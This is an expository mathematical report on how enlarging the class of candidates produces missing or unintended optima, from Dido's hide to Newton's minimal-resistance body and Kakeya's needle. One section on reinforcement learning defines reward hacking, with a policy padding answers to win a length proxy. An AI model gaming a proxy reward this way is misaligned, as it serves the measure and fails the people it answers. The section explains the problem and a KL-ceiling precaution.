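# Degenerate Optima When Objectives Are Optimised over Unrestricted Function Classes

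## How an optimum depends on the class of candidates

An optimisation problem consists of a rule that gives every candidate a score and a set of candidates from which to pick the one that scores best. The same rule can have a sensible answer over a small set and a useless answer, or none, over a larger one. Mathematicians met this difficulty in problems about curves and solid bodies, and worked out several ways to deal with it. It arises again in machine learning, where engineers choose a score and a computer searches a very large set of possible behaviours for one that scores well.

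A legend about the founding of Carthage illustrates the effect with hardly any mathematics. Elissa, a princess of Tyre whom Virgil called Dido, fled to the coast of Africa and bargained for land. In Justin's version, translated in Livius' *Pompeius Trogus on the Founding of Carthage*, she asked for as much ground as an ox-hide could cover, then ordered her people to cut the hide into the thinnest strips they could. In Appian's *The Punic Wars*, the newcomers asked for as much land as they could encompass with a hide. The Africans laughed at so small a request and swore to grant it. The Phoenicians then cut the hide round and round into a single narrow strip and enclosed the ground where the citadel later stood.

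The two versions differ in a verb. Strips laid side by side cover exactly as much ground as the whole hide did, so under Justin's wording Dido gained only because the measure changed from ground covered to ground enclosed. Under Appian's wording, the measure was enclosed ground from the start. The sellers agreed to that measure while picturing a hide in one piece, and the buyers changed only the range of things one might do with a hide.

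A hypothetical hide that covers 4 square metres when whole can be cut into a single strip 5 millimetres wide and 800 metres long. A closed curve of length L encloses the most area when it is a circle, and that area is L²/(4π). The strip can therefore enclose about 51,000 square metres, or five hectares.

### Objective, class and infimum

The *objective* is the rule that gives each candidate its score, and the *admissible class* is the set of candidates over which the objective is optimised. Hans Josef Pesch (2012) writes Dido's problem in this form, with the enclosed area as the objective and a separately named set of admissible curves, those of length L. Dido's problem is to maximise the area, but this is equivalent to minimising its negative, so the remaining definitions cover only minimisation.

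The *infimum* is the greatest number that no candidate's score falls below. It need not be the score of any candidate. If the available scores are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., the infimum is 0, but no candidate scores 0. A *minimising sequence* is a sequence of candidates whose scores approach the infimum. *The Dirichlet Problem as a Minimization Problem* (Gantumur, 2018) describes the traditional plan for finding a minimum, which is to take a minimising sequence, show that it converges, and show that the limit's score is the infimum. This plan can fail because the limit may lie outside the admissible class.

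When an objective is minimised, enlarging the class of candidates can lower the infimum but cannot raise it, because every candidate in the smaller class is also in the larger one, with the same score. The same reasoning applies when the objective is maximised, as with the area enclosed by a given perimeter. Bandle (2017), in *Dido's Problem and Its Impact on Modern Mathematics*, reports that Zenodorus proved around 150 BC that if a polygon with n sides and a given perimeter has the largest possible area, it must be regular. He also proved that, for the same perimeter, a regular polygon with more sides encloses more area, and a circle encloses more than any of them. For a perimeter of 800 metres, the areas are as follows:

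| Admissible class | Best candidate | Area in square metres |
|---|---|---|
| Polygons with at most 4 sides | Square | 40,000 |
| Polygons with at most 6 sides | Regular hexagon | 46,188 |
| All polygons | None | As near to 50,930 as one likes, never equal |
| All closed curves | Circle | 50,930 |

The objective is the same in every row. The class of all polygons has no best member, because a polygon with more sides can always do better, and the figure that these polygons approach is not a polygon.

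A better score, though, is no evidence of a better outcome. Each improvement in Dido's score, for example, was a further loss for the sellers of the land. People write an objective with certain candidates in mind, and it may rank those candidates well. A larger class adds candidates they never considered, and one of these may score best.

### Weierstrass's example

Mathematicians long assumed that if scores cannot fall below some number, some candidate must have the lowest score. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet relied on this assumption in lectures of 1856. He wanted to show that a body has a steady distribution of temperature inside it for any fixed temperatures on its surface. He argued that, among all smooth functions with the given surface values, one must obviously have the smallest "energy" (a certain integral of squared slopes), and that this function is the steady distribution. Bernhard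 Riemann built on the same reasoning, which became known as Dirichlet's principle.

Karl Weierstrass criticised Dirichlet's principle before the Academy of Sciences in Berlin on 14 July 1870. In *Über das sogenannte Dirichlet'sche Princip*, he wrote that Dirichlet's premises imply only that the energy has an infimum. He supported this with a simpler integral than Dirichlet's, whose infimum provably no admissible function attains.

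With end values of −1 and 1, the problem is to minimise

J(u) = ∫ x² u′(x)² dx, taken from x = −1 to x = 1,

over all curves u that are continuous, have a continuous slope u′, and satisfy u(−1) = −1 and u(1) = 1. The curve has to climb from −1 to 1 somewhere, and climbing adds to the score. But the factor x² makes a climb cheap near the middle of the interval. The straight line u = x, which climbs evenly, scores 2/3. Diagonal Argument's *Weierstrass's Smackdown of Dirichlet's Principle* (2020) gives a quick way to see how much lower one can go: a curve that is flat except between −1/N and 1/N, where it has slope N, scores less than 2/N.

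That curve has corners, which the class forbids. Weierstrass used smooth ones:

u(x) = arctan(x/ε) / arctan(1/ε),

where ε is any positive number. These have the right end values, and the smaller ε is, the more of the climb takes place close to zero. The slope is ε/(x² + ε²), divided by arctan(1/ε). To bound the score, replace the factor x² in the integral by the slightly larger x² + ε². One power of x² + ε² then cancels, and what remains to integrate is ε²/(x² + ε²), divided by the square of arctan(1/ε). Since the integral of ε/(x² + ε²) from −1 to 1 is 2 arctan(1/ε), the result is

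J(u) < 2ε / arctan(1/ε).

The bound is about 0.14 at ε = 0.1, 0.013 at ε = 0.01, and 0.0013 at ε = 0.001. The bound tends to zero with ε, and scores cannot be negative because the integrand is a square, so the infimum is zero.

However, no admissible curve gives an integral of zero. The integrand x²u′² is continuous and never negative, so its integral is zero only if the integrand is zero everywhere. The slope u′ must then be zero at every x other than 0, and by continuity at 0 as well. The curve is therefore constant and cannot go from −1 to 1.

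As ε shrinks, the curves approach a step that equals −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. The step is discontinuous, so it is outside the class. One could enlarge the class to include it and score a discontinuous curve by its slope on either side of the break. The step would then be a true minimum, with a score of zero. Mathematicians use the term *relaxation* for enlarging a class so that the limits of minimising sequences count as solutions.

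One could also restrict the class to curves whose slope never exceeds 10. A best curve then exists. It climbs at a slope of 10 near the middle and more and more gently further out, and it scores about 0.035. If the cap is raised to 100, a different curve is best, and the best score drops to about 0.0033. Each cap gives a well-defined optimum, but the cap is not part of the objective, and it determines how steep the best curve is.

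Even where a best candidate exists, a candidate with a nearly perfect score may look nothing like it. Gantumur gives an example due to Richard Courant, which uses Dirichlet's energy on a disc for functions that equal zero on the rim. The function that is zero everywhere has zero energy and is the minimum. One minimising sequence consists of ever taller and thinner spikes at the centre, whose kth member has height k^(1/3) and energy 2π/k^(1/3). The millionth spike has a height of 100 and an energy of about 0.06. The spikes approach zero in an averaged sense, but their height at the centre grows without bound.

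### Perron's paradox

Assuming that a best candidate exists can lead to a false conclusion, as the German mathematician Oskar Perron showed with a short argument. Suppose N is the largest positive whole number. If N were greater than 1, then N² would be greater than N, which contradicts the choice of N, so N = 1.

Every step is valid except the opening supposition. According to MacTutor's *Oskar Perron*, the paradox arose in a discussion of Jakob Steiner's attempted proof of an isoperimetric problem, like Dido's. Steiner showed how to increase the area of any figure other than a circle while keeping its perimeter, and concluded that the circle was best. Bandle credits H. A. Schwarz as the first to point out that these proofs lacked an existence theorem.

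The two arguments have the same form. Squaring improves every whole number except 1, and Steiner's constructions improve every figure except the circle. The circle really is the best figure, but 1 is the worst whole number, so the form of the argument alone can't establish that the exception is the best candidate. Steiner had shown only that if some figure encloses the most area, it is the circle. Someone still had to prove that such a figure exists. (Bandle credits Edler with completing the proof in the plane by building on one of Steiner's own arguments.) Futility Closet's *Perron's Paradox* (2009) quotes the mathematician Laurence Chisholm Young, who called the implications "devastating", because nobody can now assume that a problem has a solution.

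### Missing, trivial and unintended optima

The optimum in Weierstrass's problem is *missing*, meaning that candidates can score arbitrarily close to the infimum but none attains it, as with the polygons.

Without the two end conditions, his problem has a *trivial* optimum instead, because every constant curve is admissible and gives an objective value of exactly zero. The proof that this minimum exists takes one line, but the result is useless, because the objective only had a point when the curve was required to climb from −1 to 1.

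Dido's bargain has an unintended optimum, one the sellers did not think they were agreeing to. No knife cuts infinitely thin strips, so suppose that the narrowest a Phoenician could manage was 5 millimetres. Then there is a best way to enclose land with the hide, which is a circle of five hectares. This optimum is not trivial, since mathematicians did not prove that a circle encloses the most area until the nineteenth century.

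In this report, a *degenerate optimum* is one that scores best on an objective but defeats the objective's purpose. The term also covers the limit of a minimising sequence if that limit defeats the purpose. Dido's circle and the constant curves are both examples.

A problem with no optimum has a mathematical defect, which one can establish without knowing the problem's purpose. A problem can also have an unintended optimum because its objective does not match its purpose, even though the mathematics may be flawless. Fixing one of these faults need not fix the other. If one could slice a hide into an arbitrarily thin strip, halving the strip's width would double its length and quadruple the area it could enclose, so the area would have no upper limit and the problem would have no best answer. Setting a minimum width of 5 millimetres gives the problem a best answer, but the strip still encloses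 five hectares that the sellers did not intend to give up.

A missing optimum is not always harmful. If a farmer with 800 metres of fence may build only polygons, no polygon encloses the most area. But a regular polygon with 96 sides encloses only about 18 square metres less than the circle's 50,930, which is close enough for his purposes.

The sellers needed a different restriction, that the hide stay in one piece, but to include it in the bargain they would have had to foresee that the hide could be cut. The solution to Isaac Newton's problem of finding the body that meets the least resistance also depends on restrictions that are easy to leave unstated.

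### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, the candidates are policies. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each of the agent's actions in each situation. The objective is the policy's average reward, and the admissible class is the set of policies the training process can choose from.

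Designers care about a *true reward* that they can seldom measure directly, so they optimise an imperfect measure, the *proxy reward*, in its place. Trained systems do engage in *reward hacking*, which means gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers true reward or fails to raise it. For a program that answers questions, the true reward might be how much an answer helps the person who asked, and a crude proxy might be the answer's length. Among all policies, one that always gives long answers maximises this proxy. If the extra length helps nobody, a program that learns such a policy has hacked its reward.

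One common precaution is to start from a trusted *base policy* and keep the optimised policy near it. The usual measure of nearness is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when the two are equal. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the optimised policy's probability multiplied by the natural logarithm of that probability divided by the base policy's.

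Suppose the base policy gives long and short answers equally often, and the optimised policy gives long ones 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A policy that always gave long answers would have a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so swapping them in the 90% case gives 0.51 instead of 0.37.

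A ceiling on the divergence restricts the class of admissible policies, much as the cap on slope restricts Weierstrass's curves. With a ceiling of 0.37, the policy that does best on the length proxy gives long answers nine times in ten instead of always. The original policy gives them half the time. Which of these two policies serves people better depends on the true reward, which the calculation does not include.

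## Newton's body of least resistance

Isaac Newton asked which solid of a given length and width meets the least resistance as it moves along its axis through a thin medium. He published an answer in the *Principia* of 1687 without explaining how he had found it. The answer is correct for the solids he seems to have had in mind, but he did not fully specify them. Plakhov and Aleksenko (2008), in *The problem of the body of revolution of minimal resistance*, note that he never explicitly required the body to be convex (free of hollows). Without that condition, or another that serves the same purpose, no body has the lowest calculated resistance, and the resistance formula does not apply to some of the bodies for which it gives very low values.

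### The model and the formula

Newton's medium consists of equal, evenly spread particles that do not act on one another. The impacts are the same whether the body moves through particles at rest or the particles stream past a body at rest. Each particle travels in a straight line, bounces off the front of the body without losing energy, and flies away. The model leaves out friction, turbulence and the shape of the body's rear. Buttazzo (2025), in *The problem of minimal resistance, old and new*, calls this a rather crude approximation of real fluids, though a useful one for rarefied gases, very fast flight and slender bodies. Newton expected one of his results about globes and cylinders to be "not without application in the building of ships".

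Let the particles fall vertically at speed 1, and let u(x) be the height of the body's front above the point x of its base Ω. The steepness of the front at x is p = |∇u(x)|, the length of the gradient of u. In *Newton's problem of minimal resistance under the single-impact assumption*, Plakhov (2014) derives the resistance from the momentum that each particle gives to the body.

An elastic bounce reverses the part of the particle's velocity that is perpendicular to the surface and leaves the rest unchanged. On a surface of slope p, the perpendicular part is 1/√(1+p²), so the bounce changes the velocity by twice that amount in the perpendicular direction. Only the vertical part of this change contributes to resistance, and it is the full change multiplied by 1/√(1+p²). The particle therefore gives the body a push proportional to 2/(1+p²), which equals 2 on a flat surface, where p = 0.

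Since the particles fall vertically, the number that hit a patch of the surface depends only on the patch's area as seen from above. Adding up the pushes gives

F(u) = ∫ 1/(1 + |∇u(x)|²) dx, taken over Ω,

and the resistance is F multiplied by a constant that depends on the density and speed of the flow. In what follows, a body's score is F divided by the area of its base, so that a flat disc scores 1.

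A cone and a hemisphere with base radius 1 and height 1 both score 0.5. The cone has slope 1 everywhere, so 1/(1+p²) is always 0.5. The hemisphere has slope r/√(1−r²) at distance r from the axis, so 1/(1+p²) equals 1 − r², which averages 0.5 over the disc. The hemisphere's score agrees with Newton's proposition that a globe meets half the resistance of a cylinder of the same diameter.

The formula depends only on the steepness of the surface at each point, not on its height there or on what surrounds it. This is valid as long as no particle hits the body twice, because then nothing that happens after the first bounce matters. Plakhov states that without this condition the formula has no physical meaning.

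### Two ways to drive the score to zero

With no restriction on u, a designer can keep lowering the score by making the body taller. Over a disc of radius 1, a cone of height n has slope n and scores 1/(1+n²). A cone of height 10 scores 1/101, and the score tends to zero as the height increases. The infimum is therefore zero, but no body attains it because the integrand is positive wherever the slope is finite. Weierstrass's integral also has an infimum of zero that no candidate attains.

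The formula is accurate for these cones because a particle that glances off the side of a tall cone never hits it again. A needle therefore has little resistance in this medium. The objective does not penalise length, and the natural remedy is to bound the height, 0 ≤ u ≤ M.

The ceiling doesn't help. Buttazzo gives the example

u(x) = M sin²(n|x|),

a surface of concentric ripples that stays between 0 and M for every n. As n grows, the ripples become finer and their sides steeper, and only narrow strips along the crests and troughs remain anywhere near flat. With M = 1 and n = 100, the formula gives a score of about 0.01. It tends to zero again as n increases.

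A sawtooth shows the reason more clearly. If we cut the cone of height 10 into many thin rings and slide each ring down until it fits under the ceiling, every piece of surface keeps its slope of 10, so the score remains 0.0099. If we then reverse the slope of some rings, so that the sides of the teeth alternately rise and fall, we get a disc with fine concentric ridges. The formula gives this disc the same score as the cone.

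Their real resistances are very different. In a groove with sides of slope 1, a falling particle hits one side, bounces horizontally to the other and then goes straight back up, so it gives the body the same push as it would give a flat disc. The formula includes only the first bounce and yields half of that.

In a groove with sides of slope 10, the first bounce turns the particle by only 11.4 degrees and gives the body about 1% of the full push. But the particle then bounces from side to side, down the groove and back up, and each bounce adds another 11.4 degrees to the angle between its path and straight down. It leaves after fifteen or sixteen bounces, travelling within 9 degrees of straight up. When all the bounces are counted, a disc with fine ridges of this kind scores more than 0.99, barely less than a flat disc.

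Dido's sellers got a bad bargain because the objective did not match what they cared about. Newton's formula matches its purpose well, since it gives the exact resistance of a cone or a hemisphere in his medium. But it is a shortcut derived for bodies that each particle strikes only once, and a search over all profiles can include bodies that particles strike more than once. A degenerate optimum can therefore lie where the model fails and the minimised quantity is no longer the resistance.

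### Legendre's objection

About a century after the *Principia*, the French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre noticed that the problem needs a restriction on the sign of the slope, according to *Two-dimensional Newton's problem of minimal resistance* (Silva and Torres, 2006). The surface may fall or stay level from the axis to the rim, but must not rise. Without this condition, no solution exists. Silva and Torres describe the older literature as a case of Perron's paradox, because it derived properties of a best body without checking that one existed.

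Silva and Torres date Legendre's paper to 1788 and cite Belloni and Kawohl's *A paper of Legendre revisited* (1997). Others date Legendre's memoir on distinguishing maxima from minima in the calculus of variations to 1786. Both dates probably refer to the same work, which appeared in the Paris Academy's volume for 1786, printed in 1788.

Looking only at small changes can hide the difficulty. Silva and Torres study a flat version of the problem, in which the body is a two-dimensional outline and the integral has no factor for the circumference of the rings. If the outline's height is more than about 0.58 of its half-width, a triangle is a local minimum even when slopes of either sign are allowed, so small changes to its slopes increase the resistance. But a path that runs steeply one way and then steeply back has less resistance than the triangle, and making it steeper reduces the resistance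 further, so there is no global minimum. For solids of revolution, Newton's problem without the sign condition has no local minimum of any kind.

### Newton's profile

Newton considered bodies of revolution, whose height depends only on the distance r from the axis. For these, with base radius 1, the score is

2 ∫ r/(1+s²) dr, taken from r = 0 to r = 1,

where s is the downward slope at distance r. The factor r is there because a ring further out has more area. The total drop from the top to the rim, which is the integral of s, can be at most M.

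One can find the best profile by putting a price on height. Suppose that each unit of drop costs λ. At each distance r, the best slope is then the one that minimises r/(1+s²) + λs. Near the axis r is small, so there is little resistance to save and the cheapest choice is a flat surface. Further out a sloping surface is cheaper, and setting the derivative to zero gives

2rs/(1+s²)² = λ.

At some distance r₀ the flat and the sloping choice cost the same. Equating the two costs gives s⁴ = s², so the slope there is exactly 1, and λ = r₀/2. The surface passes abruptly from flat to a slope of 45 degrees, and gentler slopes never occur. Beyond r₀, the profile in terms of its slope is

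r = (r₀/4) · (1+s²)²/s,

u = M − (r₀/4) · (¾s⁴ + s² − ln s − 7/4),

with s increasing from 1 at the edge of the flat top. The last step is to choose r₀ so that the drop is exactly M at the rim.

At every r, Newton's profile has the slope that minimises resistance plus λ times drop, so any rival that never rises must have at least as large a total. The rival's drop is at most M, so its drop term is no larger than that of Newton's profile, and its resistance must be at least as great. Silva and Torres use an argument of this kind to prove that their two-dimensional solutions are optimal. The argument also shows why Legendre's condition matters. If s could be negative, a steep enough upward slope would make the sum as low as we liked, and no slope would minimise it.

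For a body with radius 1 and height 1, the flat top has a radius of about 0.351. The slope of the side increases from 1 at the edge of the flat top to about 1.92 at the rim, and the score is about 0.375, a quarter less than the cone's 0.5. Most of the gain comes from cutting off the tip, which lets the remaining side be steeper. A straight-sided cone truncated at a radius of 0.38 scores 0.382. Buttazzo notes that the best radial profile has a flat top for every height and radius, as Newton had anticipated, though the flat top is tiny on tall bodies. A very tall body of Newton's shape has 27/32 of the resistance of a cone with the same dimensions.

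Legendre's condition does not rule out second impacts. A surface that falls steeply and then levels off can deflect a particle from the steep part onto the gentle part. But Newton's profile, which is the optimum in Legendre's class, only gets steeper towards the rim, so every particle that bounces off it flies clear and the formula holds.

### Concave profiles without symmetry

A profile is *concave* if no straight line between two points on its surface passes above the surface. A dome is concave and a bowl is not. A body with a concave front above a flat convex base is convex, so no particle can hit it twice.

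Buttazzo reviews the version of the problem that keeps concavity and the height limit but does not require the body to be round. A best body exists. Wherever its surface has a well-defined slope, the slope is either 0 or at least 1, as on Newton's profile, so the surface must have a crease where the flat top ends. Whether it has other creases is an open question.

Newton's body does not have the least resistance among concave bodies over a circular base, even though the base and the flow are both symmetric about its axis. Wherever the best surface is smooth and lies below the top, it must be straight in at least one direction, like the side of a cone or a cylinder. Newton's surface curves both around the axis and along the profile, so some concave body that is not round has less resistance. Rotating that body about the axis gives others with the same resistance, so the problem has many solutions,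 and none of them is round.

Mathematicians know these shapes mainly from numerical work. For a base of radius 1 and a height of 1, Plakhov quotes values of the integral F of 1.18 for Newton's body and 1.14 for the best concave one, which improves the score from 0.375 to about 0.363. At height 1.5 the values of F are 0.75 and 0.70, and at height 0.4 they agree to two decimals. Dropping Newton's assumption of symmetry therefore changes the optimal shape but lowers the resistance only slightly.

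### Profiles that each particle strikes once

Concavity guarantees a single impact, but many hollow surfaces have that property too. Plakhov notes that any surface tilted by less than 30 degrees everywhere will do, whatever its shape. One can write the general condition directly from the path of a reflected particle. From a point x the particle moves horizontally in the direction −∇u(x), and the surface must not rise above its path:

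u(x − t∇u(x)) ≤ u(x) + (t/2)(1 − |∇u(x)|²)

for every t > 0 that keeps the point on the left within the base. This is the natural class for Newton's formula, as it contains exactly the profiles for which the derivation holds.

Comte and Lachand-Robert (2001) proved in *Existence of minimizers for Newton's problem of the body of minimal resistance* that, for round bodies, the class contains a best radial profile. At radius 1 and height 1, the formulas that Plakhov and Aleksenko derive from this work give a score of about 0.295. This is lower than Newton's 0.375 because the front is hollowed out where a flat top would meet the flow head-on.

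A milder version of the same idea limits how strongly the surface may curve upwards. In *The minimal resistance problem in a class of non convex bodies*, Mainini, Monteverde and colleagues (2019) require the profile u to make u − q|x|²/2 concave, where q sets the limit. For radius 1, a q of at most 1 ensures that no particle strikes twice. The best round body in this class has a shallow parabolic bowl in place of Newton's flat top. With q = 1 and height 1, their formulas give a bowl radius of about 0.41 and a score of about 0.365.

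Without symmetry the problem breaks down again. Comte and Lachand-Robert also proved that, over a strictly convex base such as a disc, no profile in a wide single-impact class attains the infimum. Plakhov found the value of the infimum, and the easier half of his argument is short. A particle that bounces off the body at distance d from the rim starts from a height of at most M, and it has to clear the rim before it falls to the level of the base. Its path therefore can't be steeper than a line that drops M over a distance d, and the particle must have given the body at least

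½(1 − M/√(M²+d²))

of the push that it would give a flat surface. Averaged over a disc of radius 1 with M = 1, this is about 0.033.

Plakhov's harder result is that some profiles score arbitrarily close to this bound. Such a profile is a plateau at almost the full height, crossed by a huge number of narrow, deep valleys that occupy very little area. Between the valleys the surface tilts steeply, typically by more than 45 degrees, and deflects each particle into a valley, and the particle escapes along it. No particle hits the surface twice, and the resistance is less than a tenth of that of Newton's body.

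No one could build it, though. Plakhov writes that the construction needs details much smaller than atoms even to match Newton's body. The ridged disc breaks the assumption that each particle hits the body at most once. The valleys respect that assumption but rely on treating particles as points and allowing surfaces of any shape, two idealisations that are normally harmless.

### Repeated impacts

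Another response is to keep the hollow bodies and correct the formula. If a particle leaves the body with vertical velocity v (upwards positive) after its last bounce, it has given the body (1+v)/2 of the full push, however many times it bounced. For a single bounce, this fraction reduces to 1/(1+p²). The corrected formula gives the resistance in Newton's medium for every body on which particles do not get trapped.

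Plakhov and Aleksenko solved this version for bodies of revolution and found that, again, no body is optimal. In a minimising sequence, the overall outline approaches a smooth convex body while the surface becomes more and more intricate. This fine structure in effect changes the law of reflection, so that particles leave almost along the outline instead of at the usual angle.

A nearly flat disc with this texture would deflect the flow sideways, halving its resistance. For bodies of revolution with radius 1 and height 1, the formula for the infimum gives about 0.118. The concentric sawtooth is such a body, so its score of 0.0099 is impossible regardless of the details of the bounces.

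For bodies that need not be round, Plakhov showed that allowing repeated impacts does not lower the infimum of the resistance below 0.033 as long as the front is the graph of a height function. Allowing overhangs but only single impacts also leaves it at 0.033. If both overhangs and repeated impacts are allowed, the infimum drops to zero, even if no particle may bounce more than twice.

No body over a disc, or any other convex base, attains zero resistance. Aleksenko and Plakhov (2008) give a brief proof in *Bodies of zero resistance and bodies invisible in one direction*. A particle cannot pass through the solid cross-section, so it must leave sideways to get past the body, and its final velocity must therefore differ from its initial velocity.

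They also show that a body with a hole can have a resistance of exactly zero. One such body is formed by rotating a triangle with angles of 30, 30 and 120 degrees about a vertical axis, with its longest side vertical and its blunt corner towards the axis. The result is a thick-walled tube whose bore narrows to a waist half as wide as the tube. A particle that falls on the upper slope bounces across the bore, hits the lower slope on the opposite side and leaves straight down at its original velocity. A particle nearer the axis falls through the waist without touching anything. The calculation of resistance is correct, and the tube is a true optimum of the corrected objective, but it is no use to a designer who needs a body of that width to carry a solid disc through the medium.

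The following table gives the results for a base of radius 1 and, except in the first row, a height limit of 1.

| Admissible class | Best body | Lowest score or infimum |
|---|---|---|
| All profiles, no height limit | None: ever taller cones | 0 |
| All profiles | None: ever finer and steeper ripples | 0 by the formula, which does not apply to them |
| Concave radial profiles | Newton's, with a flat top | 0.375 |
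| All concave profiles | Exists, not round | About 0.363 |
| Radial profiles, single impact | Exists, with a hollow front | 0.295 |
| All profiles, single impact | None: ever narrower valleys | 0.033 |
| Bodies of revolution, all impacts included | None: ever finer surface texture | 0.118 |
| All bodies over the full disc, all impacts included | None | 0 |

### What concavity does

Requiring concavity ensures that a best body exists and limits the search to bodies for which the formula holds. Other restrictions can provide one of these benefits without the other.

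If, for example, the profile can have any shape up to height 1 with slope at most 10, a best profile exists, because no point of the surface can contribute less than 1/101 of the flat value and the sawtooth achieves this almost everywhere. The formula gives this ridged disc the minimum resistance of 0.0099, but its actual resistance is above 0.99. By contrast, the single-impact condition over a disc makes the formula correct for every candidate but leaves no best one.

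The existence of an optimum rests on *compactness*, meaning that every sequence of candidates contains a subsequence that converges to a candidate. In Newton's problem, the slopes have to converge as well as the heights, because the score depends on the slopes. A surface with sawtooth ridges can approach a flat disc in height as the ridges get lower, while their sides keep a slope of 10. The formula gives 0.0099 for every surface in such a sequence but 1 for the limiting disc.

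A concave profile can't behave like this, because once it starts to fall along a line it can't rise again. It also can't be very steep except near the edge. At distance d from the edge, its slope is at most M/d, where M is the height limit, because a steeper profile would fall below the base before reaching the edge. Buttazzo explains that every sequence of concave profiles under the height limit therefore has a subsequence whose slopes converge at almost every point. The scores of that subsequence converge to the score of its limit, so if the original sequence was a minimising one, the limit is a concave profile with the lowest score.

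The concavity restriction is stricter than is physically necessary. The hollow-fronted body of revolution with a resistance of 0.295 is not concave, but each particle strikes it only once, and its resistance is about a fifth lower than that of Newton's body.

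## Three more classical problems whose answer changes with the class

A wider class does not always spoil an optimum. Johann Bernoulli's brachistochrone problem of 1696 admits every curve, and the best one could be physically built. The Kakeya needle problem, which dates from 1917, has a sensible answer only if the admissible shapes are suitably restricted. In the Lavrentiev phenomenon, discovered in 1926, restricting the class makes the result worse because it excludes the best curve and every curve that scores nearly as well.

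### Fastest descent

A bead starts from rest and slides without friction down a wire to a lower point some way to the side. Bernoulli asked which shape of wire gets it there soonest. After falling through a depth y, the bead moves at speed √(2gy), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, whatever route it took. The time is therefore the integral of

√(1 + y′²) / √(2gy)

over the horizontal distance.

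In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo argued that a bead descends faster along a circular arc than along any chain of the arc's chords. He inferred that the arc is the fastest path of all. The table gives the times for a drop of 1 and a run of 1, in units of 1/√g, assuming the bead loses no speed at corners.

| Wire | Time |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.000 |
| Two equal chords of the quarter circle | 1.875 |
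| Four equal chords of the quarter circle | 1.858 |
| Quarter circle | 1.854 |
| Cycloid | 1.826 |

Galileo's comparison is correct, but it covers only the arc and the chains of chords inscribed in it. Bernoulli's challenge, printed in *Acta Eruditorum* in June 1696, allowed any curve. *The Lavrentiev phenomenon* (Cerf and Mariconda, 2024) credits Bernoulli with the correct solution in 1697.

Bernoulli treated the bead as a ray of light. Light takes the quickest path, and when it passes through layers in which it travels at different speeds, it bends so that the sine of its angle to the vertical, divided by its speed, stays the same. A bead on the fastest wire must obey the same rule, with a speed proportional to √y. The wire therefore starts out vertical, and the square of the sine grows in proportion to the depth. The curve with this property is a cycloid, the path of a point on the rim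 of a rolling wheel:

x = r(θ − sin θ), y = r(1 − cos θ).

The cycloid passes through (1, 1) when the wheel has a radius r of about 0.573 and turns through an angle θ of about 2.412 radians. The time is θ√(r/g), or 1.826 units, 1.5% less than for the quarter circle.

For a longer run, the fastest wire may dip below its end point and climb back up. With a drop of 1 and a run of 3, it reaches a depth of about 1.24, and the descent takes 3.19 units of time. If the wire may not go below the end point, the fastest one reaches that level early and then runs flat, which takes 3.23. A designer might not have thought of the dip, but it shortens the travel time, as the designer wanted.

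The wide class is harmless here for two reasons. The formula for the speed holds on every smooth wire, so a search can't exploit a region where the model fails. The objective itself also penalises extreme shapes, because a detour that gains speed adds length.

### The Kakeya needle

In 1917 Sōichi Kakeya asked for the smallest convex region of the plane in which a needle of length 1 can be turned end to end. A disc of diameter 1 is large enough and has area π/4, about 0.785. Gyula Pál proved around 1920 that the smallest is an equilateral triangle of height 1, with area 1/√3, about 0.577. The region has to hold the needle in every direction, so it must be at least 1 wide in every direction, and the triangle is the smallest such convex region.

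The region can be smaller if it need not be convex. A *deltoid* is the three-pointed curve that a point on a circle traces as the circle rolls inside another three times as wide. Cunningham and Schoenberg (1965) verify in *On the Kakeya Constant* that if the small circle has radius 1/4, the part of any tangent that lies inside the curve has length exactly 1. The needle can therefore turn by sliding round as a tangent. The deltoid's area is π/8, or about 0.393, which is half that of the disc. Kakeya seems to have thought it the smallest possible region of any shape.

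Abram Besicovitch proved in 1928 that there is no best region, because the area can be as small as one likes. He had already built the main part of the construction. According to *The Kakeya problem, and connections to harmonic analysis*, he was working on a problem about integration in 1917 and needed a set of zero area that contains a line segment in every direction. He published the set in a Russian journal in 1920, but civil war and blockade had cut Russia off, and he did not know of Kakeya's question.

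The construction, in a version that Oskar Perron simplified, starts from Pál's triangle. With one end at the apex, the needle can swing through 60 degrees inside it. Cut the triangle in two from the apex to the middle of the base, and slide one half along the base towards the other. Sliding does not rotate anything, so each half still holds needles in all the directions it held before. But the halves now overlap, so together they cover less ground. The new figure consists of a smaller copy of the triangle with two horns on top. If the copy is α times as tall as the original, the figure covers

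α² + 2(1 − α)²

of the original area. This is smallest at α = 2/3, where it equals 2/3, so one cut and one slide remove a third of the area.

To go further, cut the triangle from the apex into 4, 8, 16 or more slivers with equal bases, and overlap them in neighbouring pairs. Each pair becomes a small triangle with two horns. These small triangles fit side by side just as the slivers did, so one can overlap them in pairs in turn, carrying the horns along, until a single figure remains. Suppose that the procedure with half as many slivers leaves at most a fraction m of the area. One more round then leaves at most α²m + 2(1 − α)², and the best choice of α brings this down to 2m/(m + 2). Starting from m = 1, we find that 2^k slivers leave at most

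2/(k + 2)

of the original area. Four slivers leave a half and eight leave two fifths. To get down to a tenth takes 262,144 slivers, and a hundredth takes about 4 × 10^59.

Three of these figures, each rotated 60 degrees from the last, together contain the needle in every direction. With 128 slivers in each figure, their combined area is at most 0.385, already less than the deltoid's.

The needle must still get from one sliver to the next. The edges along which two neighbouring slivers were joined are parallel after the slide, so the needle only has to move between parallel lines. Pál's trick was to slide the needle along its own line, turn it very slightly, slide it along the new line until it reaches the second line, and turn it back. The slides cover no area because the needle has no width. If the lines are 0.1 apart and the turn is 0.001 radians, the needle must travel 100 times its own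 length, but the two turns sweep an area of only 0.001. A smaller turn sweeps less area but needs a longer trip.

The area calculation is correct for every one of these regions, so the result is not a modelling error. But anyone who wanted the smallest room in which to turn a pole would get a web of slits that reaches a hundred pole lengths in some directions. The infimum of the area is zero, and no region in which the needle can turn attains it. A set that only has to contain a needle in each direction can have zero area, as *The Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) explains, but the needle can't turn in such a set.

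One could forbid the distant slits or the holes between them. H. J. van Alphen showed in 1941 that the area can still be arbitrarily small even if the region must lie inside a circle of radius slightly more than 2.

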